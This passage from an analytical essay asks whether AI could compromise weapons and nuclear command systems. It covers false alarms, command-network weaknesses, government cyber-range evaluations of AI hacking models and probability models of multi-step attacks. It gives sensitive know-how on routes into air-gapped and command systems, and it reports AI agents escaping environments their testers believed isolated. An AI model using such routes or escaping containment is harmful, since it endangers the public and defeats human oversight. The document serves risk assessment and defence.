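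The accident is good evidence about the fourth condition. One faulty part cut off 50 missiles, so an attacker who could cause the same fault would not have to reach each silo separately. The accident is not evidence about the first three, because the fault began inside the launch centre and nobody had to introduce it from outside. It also happened on a quiet Saturday, while an attacker would probably wait for a crisis. Blair reported that President Obama then ordered a wider review, which found other weaknesses, including one that could have let hackers disable missiles for days or weeks. The government has not published that review.

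A similar outage would matter less to a submarine. A crew at sea can wait an hour for an order because an enemy is unlikely to find the boat in that time. A missile in a silo may have less than half an hour before an incoming warhead destroys it, so even a short delay could prevent its launch.

### False alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at several American command centres showed a large Soviet missile attack. Somebody had loaded a training tape into a working computer in the warning system. Fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, although the president was not aboard. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations directly, learned that they had detected nothing, and dismissed the alarm within about six minutes.

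The false attack appeared on the screens despite the two kinds of sensor because the tape's data entered the system after the point where the real sensors' data came together. An attacker who reached that point could imitate both kinds of sensor at once. The officers avoided disaster because they had another way to contact the stations.

Lin argues that an AI responsible for combining the sensor data would almost certainly have mistaken the tape for a real attack, because a realistic exercise includes everything the sensors would report in a real attack. This argument is convincing if the AI sees only the combined data. An AI that could also query each station might have reached the officers' conclusion as quickly as they did. Lin's example is therefore stronger evidence against relying on an AI that sees only the combined data than against using AI at all.

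Other false alarms contained obvious clues that no attack was under way. In June 1980, a faulty chip made the number of incoming missiles shown on American screens fluctuate. In September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov dismissed a satellite warning of five American missiles, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more. Someone faking an attack would try to avoid giving such clues, so the history of false alarms probably makes human judgement look more reliable than it would be against an intelligent attacker.

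### Doubts about the arsenal

An attacker can weaken a government's confidence in its weapons without changing how they work. If engineers found unfamiliar code on a computer used to maintain missiles, they might need months to confirm that the missiles were unharmed. Given the test results GAO published in 2018, no government could easily assume the missiles were unharmed.

In peacetime, the main consequence would be inspections and repairs. In a crisis, leaders who doubted their weapons might give more commanders the authority to launch, or plan to fire early in case more weapons failed. They might also back down, which could be what the attacker wanted. Falsely claiming to have hacked the missiles might have some of the same effects and would require no access.

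### What other countries have disclosed

At a Senate hearing in March 2013, Senator Bill Nelson asked General Robert Kehler, then head of US Strategic Command, whether Russia and China could stop a cyberattack from launching one of their nuclear missiles. Kehler, who knew more about the subject than the public does, replied, "Senator, I don't know."

Britain has disclosed that its submarine crews can launch without a code from London. A handwritten letter from the prime minister, locked in a safe on board, tells the captain what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. An enemy therefore can't prevent a British launch by cutting communications, but Britain has to trust its crews more than the United States does. The BBC reported in 2007 that Britain's older nuclear bombs, which it retired in 1998, had only a lock like a bicycle's.

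Russia's president, defence minister and chief of the general staff are each thought to have a briefcase for sending launch orders. Former Soviet officers have described Perimeter, a system that could let a crew in a bunker launch the country's missiles if the system lost contact with the leadership and its sensors detected nuclear explosions. If these accounts are right, lost communication is one of the conditions for a launch through Perimeter. Nobody outside Russia can say with confidence how Perimeter works today.

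China long kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles, so no intruder could have launched those weapons by computer alone. The Pentagon believes China is now moving part of its force to higher readiness. Pakistan says it uses coded locks and a two-person rule, but outsiders can't verify this, and Israel doesn't officially admit to having nuclear weapons. North Korea passed a law in 2022 that calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system. If North Korea followed that law, an attacker who meant only to disrupt its communications could cause a launch.

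### New equipment and more connections

GAO reported in 2016 that part of the American nuclear command system still ran on a 1970s computer with eight-inch floppy disks. An attacker would have had to learn a machine that hardly anyone else still used. The officer in charge of it, Lieutenant Colonel Jason Rossi, went further in 2019, telling the news site C4ISRNET, "You can't hack something that doesn't have an IP address." That is too strong, because malware can also spread on memory sticks. By the time he spoke, the Air Force had replaced the floppy disks with modern storage.

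Much of the rest has yet to be replaced. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), a summary of a workshop with 30 specialists, describes more than 200 programmes within NC3. Modernisation was at an early stage, and much of the equipment was too old to run modern AI. The participants saw this as a chance to decide where AI belongs before anyone installs it.

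As with other weapons, switching to networked digital equipment gives attackers more connections to target, but engineers can build in strong encryption and verified compartments from the start. Whether the switch helps attackers overall depends on how well engineers do this work, and they will publish little about it.

The boundary of the nuclear system is also unclear. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, according to Shanahan's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025). Shanahan, a retired general, adds that official descriptions leave out a "staggering number" of other networks and sensors that feed into these systems or could do so. RAND's *How might future C2 and counter-C2 systems affect strategic stability?* found that non-nuclear command systems are becoming more connected and more vulnerable, and increasingly rely on commercial satellites,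 cloud services and undersea cables. An attacker might therefore influence a nuclear decision through a company that doesn't consider itself part of a nuclear system. This access would mostly help the attacker introduce false information or cause delays, because such companies don't hold launch codes.

Equipment shared by conventional and nuclear forces can also cause misunderstandings. Lin imagines a conventional war in which one side lets an AI attack satellites that help the enemy aim ordinary weapons. If the same satellites also serve nuclear forces, the enemy may mistake their loss for the start of a nuclear attack, even though nobody has interfered with its nuclear command system.

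Major General Ty Neuman, a planner at the Air Force command responsible for bombers and land-based missiles, has suggested having AI pick the fastest and most secure route for sending nuclear orders from the national leadership to the forces (TWZ, *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*, 2025). If somebody corrupted such an AI, it could delay an order or send it through a compromised link, but it could not forge one as long as only the sender and the crews held the codes.

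### AI advice and promises of human control

Computers already help interpret warnings. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes programs with fixed rules that identify missile launches and pass the data to human operators to check. It also describes Pathfinder, which combines data from more than 300 sensors for the US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America.

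Specialists disagree about how far AI has gone beyond this. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. The workshop's participants said AI was already in some NC3 systems, mainly in early warning. Much of the disagreement is about whether older programs with fixed rules count as AI. But Neuman had already said publicly that AI "has to be part of" the next generation of NC3, so Shanahan's statement was probably too strong for the United States.

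Several governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. Since 2022 the United States has said that a person will take part in every step that is "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision about using them. Britain has promised to keep "human political control" of its nuclear weapons however it uses AI. Both countries and France made a similar statement in 2022, though Shanahan notes that it does not mention AI. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the agreement isn't binding.

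Two years later, Presidents Trump and Xi reached a broader but vaguer understanding in Shenzhen. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said afterwards that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both his remarks and the Chinese state news agency's account, in which Xi spoke only of keeping AI under human control. Neither version mentions nuclear weapons, and neither government has explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). On the same trip, the two leaders and Vladimir Putin promised to hold talks on nuclear risks but set no timetable, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*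 (2026) reports.

At a meeting in December 2026, the 75 members of the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. All nine of those states boycotted the meeting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations* (2026). MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* describes three US Senate bills from 2026 that would restrict AI's role in nuclear operations, including one that would bar the Pentagon from using AI to authorise a launch. In October, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include limits on military AI in the next annual defence act.

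These promises deal with the least likely danger. Lin notes that nobody has seriously proposed letting a computer decide to launch. A president who orders a strike because an AI misread radar data would still meet most of the promises' requirement for human control. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* similarly objects that it is unclear what human control means if leaders depend on AI assessments or have no time to question them. The American wording is stronger than most because it covers "informing" the president as well as carrying out his decision, but the government has not publicly listed which actions it considers critical.

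The promises also restrict only a government's own AI, not an AI that somebody else sends or one that breaks in without orders. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes two proposals for such cases. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command system. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes a ban on autonomous attacks of this kind and a military hotline for incidents involving AI. Lin doubts that countries could verify limits on AI in nuclear systems, even with very intrusive inspections.

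### Why a crisis changes the odds

An attacker has to defeat several independent safeguards to cause an unauthorised launch. To deceive or disrupt, the attacker needs only to change what a few people believe, or slow their communication, for perhaps ten minutes. Sensors and radios are also more exposed than a lock, because they have to accept signals from outside, while a lock can reject everything except the right code.

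In peacetime, officers have good reason to doubt a warning. Suppose a warning system raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000 and never misses a real attack. If the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million, an alarm has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being real. If a crisis raises the daily chance to 1 in 100, the same alarm is about 91 per cent likely to be real. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a forged warning that officers would doubt in peacetime could deceive leaders in a crisis.

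Several of the five effects could strengthen one another. A country about to launch a nuclear attack might first try to cut its enemy's communications, so a lost link would make a false warning more believable. It would also make the warning harder to check. In 1979, the officers needed working lines to the radar and satellite stations to check theirs. Sisson and Jiang warn that Washington or Beijing might have only minutes to decide whether the other government was behind an AI's interference with a nuclear command network.

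Interfering with a warning system would still fall short of the strong form of the claim, because the attacker could not count on a particular result. Leaders might wait, call the other side or decide to ride out a first strike, and every false alarm so far has ended without a launch. But a launch could still follow if an attacker was willing to gamble, or if an AI interfered with a warning system by mistake.

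## What AI systems have done against defended networks

People carried out most of the attacks described so far. In 2026, AI models broke into simulated company networks without human help, and a US senator said that one model had got into almost all of the US government's classified systems. The simulations are well documented. The senator's claim concerns targets much closer to weapons, but little is public about the test behind it.

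### The claim about classified systems

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026 and offered it only to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking. On 11 June, Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours". He said he had heard this from General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and US Cyber Command.

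Shashank Joshi, defence editor of *The Economist*, quoted the remark in an article. The remark spread on social media, and some people took it to mean that an AI had hacked the NSA. Joshi responded on 21 June that he had quoted Warner accurately but that the posts had left out important context, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*. "It would be a mistake to read that literally, I think," he wrote in a post quoted in Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened*.

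Two days later, an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a more modest account, which KIRO 7 published as *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The official said that Mythos had identified certain flaws within hours during an authorised test run by Anthropic and US intelligence agencies, but that this did not mean it could exploit them within that time. Unconfirmed accounts also circulated online. According to one, Warner had misunderstood Rudd. According to another, the testers already had access to the classified networks and used Mythos to work faster.

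Warner's and the official's accounts conflict less than they first appear to. The official did not say that the flaws went unexploited, so Mythos or the human testers may have used some of them later. Both men also had reasons to describe events as they did. A dramatic example would support Warner's argument that the government should test advanced models before their release, and an official would not want to advertise that classified systems are weak. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

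Without a published report, outsiders can't tell how impressive the result was. It depends on several facts that nobody has disclosed:

| Undisclosed fact | Stronger evidence of hacking ability | Weaker evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What the model attacked | Live systems with their usual defences | Replicas built for the test |
| Where it started | Outside the classified networks | Inside, with an ordinary user's account |
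| What the testers supplied | Nothing a stranger wouldn't have | Source code, passwords or network plans |
| Who did the work | The model alone | Skilled testers using it as a tool |
| What counted as breaking in | Control of a system | A list of flaws |
| Who was on guard | Defenders trying to stop it | Nobody |

Commentators have filled these gaps differently. Virtual Uncle's *The NSA Didn't Say Mythos Hacked America*, a newsletter post, considers a test on replicas the most credible reading. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) instead says that the agencies ran Mythos against their own classified environments, and that this was not an intrusion from outside. Whether it was an outside intrusion probably matters more here than whether the systems were live or copies.

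A classified network can be air-gapped and still connect thousands of computers to one another. An attacker who starts on one of them can break into many others without crossing the gap. Warner's words could therefore be literally true even if Mythos never reached a system isolated from its starting point.

If the agencies gave Mythos access to the networks, they met the first two of the five conditions for it. The test would then be evidence about the third condition, what the systems accept, though finding a flaw without exploiting it is only a step towards meeting that condition. The test would provide almost no evidence about the fourth, since breaking into a classified network doesn't by itself affect a weapon. It would provide evidence about the fifth if defenders were watching and had a chance to react.

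### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

The UK AI Security Institute has published much more about its own tests. It uses *cyber ranges*, simulated networks built for practising attacks. In one, called The Last Ones, the model starts with access to a company's network and has to take data from a protected internal database.

The attack has 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones. The model has to explore the network, steal passwords, move between machines and work out how unfamiliar programs operate. AISI estimates the attack would take people about 20 hours.

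AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, the first version of Mythos, was the first model to complete all 32 steps. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026 and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit.

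AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10, up from 2 in the first results, which Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) had reported.

The improvement from 3 to 6 may be partly luck. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, the later one would still score at least three higher in about 13 per cent of such comparisons. A real improvement could also be smaller than it appears from the doubled score, because a small gain in reliability at each step of a long attack greatly increases the chance of finishing. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that succeeded at about 96.3 per cent of the steps it tried would finish 30 per cent of its attempts, and one that succeeded at about 98.4 per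 cent would finish 60 per cent.

AISI made the range easier to attack than a well-run company network. The range had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. In terms of the five conditions, AISI provided the path and the access and removed the risk of being caught, so the range mainly tested the third condition, repeatedly and on different machines.

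A second range, Cooling Tower, focuses on *operational technology*, the computers that run physical equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office systems and did not complete the range, so its failure was not good evidence about its skill with industrial systems. The later version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

Cooling Tower is the closest of AISI's published results to what Stuxnet did. But the network was also small and undefended, and the attacker already had access to it. A simulation may leave out physical quirks like those of the centrifuges at Natanz.

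AISI also tracks progress with a set of shorter hacking tasks. It measures a task's length by the time a human expert would need, and estimates the longest tasks a model can complete 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, or about 5.9-fold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

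AISI had six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all of them every time. AISI therefore needed harder tests to measure the limits of the best models.

### Zero Energy

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) gives results from the hardest range AISI had built. It reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

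Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Unlike The Last Ones, it had no route built in for the model to find. According to Help Net Security, its protections included separate office, management and research systems, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and security software on the machines.

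The models started on a computer that could reach the network, but they had no account on the network. They had to recover the scrambled password, or *hash*, of the main administrator of the research systems. On many Windows networks, an attacker can log in with a hash without knowing the password.

GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 worth of tokens to complete the UK AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range, while the older GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) says GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours, but this was its fastest run. *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI* (Antipov, 2026) puts that run at 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50.

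Antipov also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. This is very good evidence that the model could usually break into this network, but not that it always would. A model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would have about a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding in all 12 attempts.

| | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Small company | Industrial equipment | Research company |
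| Did the designers leave a route in? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Security software | None | None | On the machines |
| People or AI responding to the attack | None | None | None |
| Model | Later Mythos Preview | Later Mythos Preview | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Successful attempts | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 12 of 12 |

Even RAND's lowest class of attacker, with up to $1,000 to spend, could afford a typical run by either model. The attacker would also need a connection to the target's network and a version of the model without the safeguards that normally make it refuse such work, which AISI had disabled.

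Criminals may not always need an AI company to remove a model's safeguards, because anyone can download an *open-weight* model and alter it. AISI found in 2025 that such models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models at hacking, and in July 2026 that the gap had narrowed. It cautioned that open-weight models might not match the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If they eventually do, the small groups described earlier will have skills they could not previously afford to hire.

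AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because bigger budgets, better tools or human guidance could improve them. But several features of the test made the attack easier. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because it worked badly in the simulation. The machines lacked recent security updates. The models had to get past automatic defences, but nobody was watching for intruders or investigating unusual activity.

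The most important flaw for judging air gaps was a configuration error in the router that directs traffic between the range's networks. AISI meant the models to start outside and take over some exposed machines before reaching the protected ones, but the error let them skip that stage by making their traffic look as if it came from inside. The results are therefore better evidence of how well the models could attack protected systems once they could reach them than of how well they could get past the outer boundary.

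AISI, SpecterOps and the NCSC presumably did not expect this, although they had spent five months on the range. In several other tests in 2026, AI agents got out of environments that the testers believed were isolated. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes one of these, the July case. An owner's statement that a system is isolated is therefore weak evidence until somebody has tested the isolation.

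The NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, cautioned that Zero Energy did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). He also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

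The AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC has seen on real organisations were less inventive than the attacks on Zero Energy. The NCSC noted a marked rise in the real attacks from September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. The attackers used AI to search internet-facing systems for known weaknesses and try to exploit them. The tools did nothing that an ordinary attacker couldn't do, but the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent.

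This may be because criminals had worse models, or because easy targets were plentiful. Someone who can break into an unpatched server in minutes has little reason to spend 15 hours on a hardened one. The NCSC also knows only about attacks that somebody noticed and reported, so it could have missed the most skilful ones.

For weapons, this kind of search would have the greatest effect on systems such as a contractor's email server or a supplier's website, which are exposed to it, unlike the planning computer at the air base. More attackers will probably reach the suppliers, where the simulated supply-chain attacks described earlier would begin.

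### Finding and fixing flaws

Defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses before an attacker does. In April 2026 Anthropic set up Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos to companies and other organisations to search important software for flaws. The test on classified systems was part of the project. By late May about 200 organisations had joined.

Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to IBTimes UK. That is about 200 a day over seven weeks. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its critical systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing the model. Mythos also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

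Models can also find dangerous combinations of minor mistakes. In one AISI experiment, a model found that an ordinary user of a cloud computing system could reach other people's work and data by chaining five steps. AISI's engineers could follow the route but doubted that a routine review would have found it. The discovery cost less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project cost less than £1,000.

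The American government restricted foreign access to Mythos in June, and Anthropic responded by disabling it for its customers, though some Glasswing partners in the United States kept an earlier version. More than 100 security specialists objected in a letter to the government. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says* quotes them as calling Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". If they are right, restricting one model still leaves both defenders and attackers with other capable models.

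The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI thinks hacking skill increasingly emerges as a by-product of general improvements in programming and working independently. This is a reason to expect more such models, since a company that only wants to build a better programming assistant may also make it better at hacking.

Fixing flaws takes longer than finding them. According to an article linked by SecurityWeek, Mythos had detected 23,000 potential vulnerabilities in 1,000 open-source projects. Someone still has to check whether each one is real. Even at an hour each, that would take 13 people a year, before anyone had written or tested a fix. Many of these projects depend on volunteers with little time, like the one who maintained XZ Utils.

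Most published figures are counts of flaws that the models found. Mozilla's figure of 271 is a count of repairs, but it doesn't show how long each one took. So there is no good public measure of how much AI has shortened the time between finding a flaw and removing it from the computers people use.

The NCSC now advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours rather than days. Weapons programmes can rarely do this because testing a single patch may take months, though AI could help with the testing. Haigh also advised taking old systems offline if their owners can't scan, patch or monitor them effectively. Many older weapons fit that description, so better AI hackers are a reason to rely more on air gaps, provided the weapons are actually isolated from other networks.

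An armed force that has a weapon's source code may have an advantage over attackers. It can give a model the code and manuals and let it search openly for flaws for months, while an attacker has to work with whatever it can steal. An attacker with the same model will also tend to find the same flaws, which the armed force may already have fixed. This advantage shrinks if the attacker has a better model or the armed force is slow to fix the flaws it finds.

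### What the tests have not measured

All of AISI's ranges gave the model a network connection to its target and measured how well it could find and use flaws in systems it could reach. None included an air gap, so none tested whether a model could get code onto an isolated computer or control it afterwards.

The results still matter for air-gapped weapons because people prepare the data for those weapons on other machines. Suppose someone at the air base makes the Monday disc on an office computer with an internet connection. A model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra might well take over that computer, especially if nobody was monitoring it, and tamper with the disc. The model would then have met the second condition without a spy or an accomplice, much as the operators of the frameworks ESET calls "connected" did.

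According to AISI's technical report, which Help Net Security quotes, the models in Zero Energy "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" and built or repaired their own tools. This method depends on seeing the result of each experiment, so it would be much harder to use against the planning computer.

If an attack on the planning computer required 500 such experiments, and one disc went in and out each week, the attack would take almost ten years. The model could avoid much of this delay by practising on an exact copy, if it could find out what software the real computer ran. It could also put a program on the disc to run the experiments without waiting for instructions. AISI's ranges don't show how well that would work, because in all of them the model stayed in contact with its target throughout the attack.

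## How far greater capability would change the answer

AISI's cyber ranges mostly measured how well models find and use flaws, and the models quickly got better at this. A far more capable AI would presumably do better still. But someone would still have to carry the disc into the room at the air base, and the AI would still have to wait until Monday.

### Which obstacles skill reduces

| Obstacle | What a more capable attacker could do | What would remain |
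|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | Search more code and combine minor mistakes | Systems with little code or few flaws |
| Writing code that works first time | Test it against every configuration the attacker knows about | Configurations the attacker doesn't know about |
| Planning | Prepare for more of the things that could go wrong | Events nobody outside could foresee |
| Deceiving people | Write convincing messages to thousands of them | Call-backs, secret codes and people who report the message |
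| Being near the target | Hire someone, or take over a device already there | The need for a person or device in the right place |
| Secret configurations | Steal documents from suppliers | Details that nobody wrote down or that stay on isolated machines |
| Test replicas | Build a simulation | Physical quirks that the simulation leaves out |
| Feedback | Send code that adapts by itself | Failures the attacker never hears about |
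| Waiting for a carrier | Tamper with the data of several carriers | The date of the next delivery |

Skill helps an attacker most with the first four obstacles. The other five depend on where the target is, what outsiders know about it and how often anything enters it. A capable attacker can often find a substitute, such as a hired courier or a simulation, but substitutes take time or money, and involving more people makes discovery more likely.

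Suppose the attacker is unsure about ten facts about the planning computer, each with two possible answers, such as which of two versions of the mapping software it runs. That makes 1,024 possible configurations. An attacker who guessed one configuration per disc and sent one disc a week could need almost 20 years to find the right one. A better programmer could send a single disc with code that checks all ten facts on arrival and adapts to the results. That would largely remove the need for feedback, but only if the attacker knew which ten facts to check. A small program that a technician wrote years ago and never documented could still make the code crash.

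Nuclear systems are even harder to practise on. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, pointed out on the 80,000 Hours podcast in November 2025 that a state can't test its malware on an enemy's real NC3 networks, because the enemy might mistake the test for the start of a nuclear attack. It has to use a model of the networks, and secrecy limits how accurate the model can be. The political scientist Jon Lindsay wrote in the Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* that the difficulty of gaining remote access to NC3 and secretly controlling it "cannot be overstated", although he thinks most nuclear-armed states have some ability to attempt it.

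Some limits come from mathematics. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) sets out a technical case that even advanced AI would struggle with a lack of data and with the limits of information theory, the mathematics of how much anyone can learn from a signal. Encryption is a simple example. A computer that tried a billion billion keys every second would need about ten trillion years to try every 128-bit key. A clever attacker would instead look for a flaw in the cipher or steal the key, but if the cipher has no flaw and the key is out of reach, being cleverer doesn't help.

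A state can already deal with many of the last five obstacles because it has spies, stolen designs and places to test equipment. An AI acting alone starts with none of these. The same improvement in hacking skill could therefore make a state much more dangerous to an air-gapped weapon while leaving an AI acting alone still unable to get in.

### A worked example

Suppose an attacker has a 30 per cent chance of meeting each of the five conditions, given success at the earlier ones. The chance of meeting all five is 0.3⁵, or 0.24 per cent. Now suppose AI raises two of those chances to 90 per cent. These might be the chances of meeting the third condition, that the system accepts what the attacker sends, and the fifth, that nobody catches the attack in time, since both depend heavily on finding flaws and on deception. The chance of meeting all five rises to 0.9² × 0.3³, or 2.2 per cent.

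That is nine times the original figure but still low. Perfect skill would add little, because even with both chances at 100 per cent the total would be only 2.7 per cent. What happens over many attempts depends on what the attacker can change between them:

| Attempts by the improved attacker | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| One | 2.2% |
| Fifty, all independent | 67% |
| Unlimited, but each failure has a 20% chance of ending the campaign | About 10% |
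| Unlimited, but the other three conditions are fixed facts about the target | At most 2.7% |

The 67 per cent is 1 − (1 − 0.0219)⁵⁰. Without AI, fifty independent attempts would give the attacker about 11 per cent.

Each attempt can end in three ways. It succeeds (2.2 per cent), it fails and ends the campaign (20 per cent of the remaining 97.8, or 19.6 per cent), or it fails and the attacker tries again. With unlimited attempts, one of the first two must eventually happen, and the chance that it is success is 2.2 ÷ (2.2 + 19.6), or about 10 per cent. A real defender might end a campaign by arresting a courier, replacing every disc or fixing the flaw.

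The last row applies if repeating the attack doesn't give the attacker a fresh chance at the other three conditions. Suppose the machine that prepares the Monday disc is also isolated, in a building the attacker can't get into. The fiftieth attempt will then fail for the same reason as the first. The attacker doesn't know beforehand whether a path exists, whether it can reach that path, or whether the weapon's design allows the intended damage. If each of these has a 30 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is 2.7 per cent, however many attempts the attacker makes.

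An attacker could get close to the 67 per cent by trying fifty unrelated weapons and accepting whichever one failed. That might be enough for a terrorist group, but it would be much less useful to a state that needs to disable one particular radar.

### Objections to multiplying the steps

People often argue that AI disasters are unlikely by listing the steps they would require. A column in Scientific American quotes the robotics engineer Alan Winfield, who in 2014 described such a disaster as a long series of ifs, beginning with whether anyone can build an AI equal to a human. According to the column, a failure at any step would prevent the disaster. This is true of a single chain of events, but there are three reasons to distrust the small number you get by multiplying the probabilities of the steps.

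The conditions are often correlated, because a target that fails to scan discs probably also fails to notice intruders. Suppose half of all targets are badly run and half are well run, and an attacker has a 55 per cent chance of meeting each condition against the first group and a 5 per cent chance against the second. The average for each condition is still 30 per cent, but the average chance of meeting all five is now about 2.5 per cent, ten times the earlier figure. An attacker who can tell which targets are badly run has a 5 per cent chance of meeting all five conditions against each of those.

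An attacker also usually has several routes. If a disc, an altered update, a deceived technician and a false signal each had an independent 2.2 per cent chance of working, the chance of at least one working would be about 8.5 per cent. In practice the routes are only partly independent. For instance, if the aircraft has a separate flight computer that ignores bad instructions from the planning system, the disc and the update will both fail at the fourth condition.

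People also tend to choose cautiously low probabilities for each step, and multiplying them compounds the error. If five steps each have a 50 per cent chance and someone estimates 30 per cent for each, the total is too low by a factor of 13. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate for president. Even odds at each stage gave Trump about a 2 per cent chance, but he won the nomination the next summer. Part of the problem was that surviving the early stages made the later ones much easier. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, calls this kind of mistake the *multiple-stage fallacy*.

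A list of steps can also make success look too likely if it leaves out a necessary one, and people who have never worked on a weapon may leave out several. This calculation is therefore a poor way to estimate the risk of an AI getting into a weapon. It is more useful for deciding what to ask about a particular weapon, especially whether a failed attempt has consequences for the attacker and whether the next attempt faces the same obstacles.

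### Attacks nobody has foreseen

The best argument for the claim is that defenders can test a weapon only against attacks they have thought of. A proof can cover more than tests do, but only if its assumptions hold. An attacker who searches better than the defenders will sometimes find an attack that neither covers, much as the evolutionary search found a circuit that worked as a radio.

The history of flaws in computer memory supports this argument. After Yoongu Kim and colleagues reported Rowhammer, a flaw that lets repeated reads change data in memory, manufacturers added protection to their chips. In 2020 Pietro Frigo and colleagues used an automated search to find read patterns that got past this protection on 13 of the 42 modules they tested. A year later Patrick Jattke and colleagues searched a wider range of patterns and changed data on all 40 modules they tested. The protection had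 worked against the patterns its designers knew about, but a fairly simple program found others. A much more capable AI would probably find more weaknesses, including in parts of a computer that nobody has examined in this way.

Security engineers often reply that alarming research papers describe attacks with long lists of preconditions. For Rowhammer to give an attacker control of a machine, all of these normally have to be true:

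- The machine runs the attacker's code.
- The attacker knows which memory and operating system it uses, and which piece of data to change.
- The code can run undisturbed for long enough, which may be minutes or days.
- Nothing corrects the changed data or compares it with the results of another computer.
- The machine doesn't crash first.

A home computer may meet all of these, because its browser runs code from any website its owner visits, but a small flight-control computer may meet none. It can run a fixed program from memory that software can't alter, and compare its results many times a second with those of two other computers doing the same work. To get past that comparison, the attacker would have to cause the same fault in at least two of the computers at almost the same moment.

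An attack's preconditions can weaken over time. In 2015 researchers led by Daniel Gruss triggered Rowhammer from a script in a web page, so the victim no longer had to install a program. In 2018 Gruss and others showed that network traffic alone could change data in some machines. But the 2018 attack required a fast network connection and suitable hardware, and the attackers couldn't choose which data changed. The researchers had cleverly replaced the original preconditions with different ones, some of which are harder to meet at an air base than on the internet.

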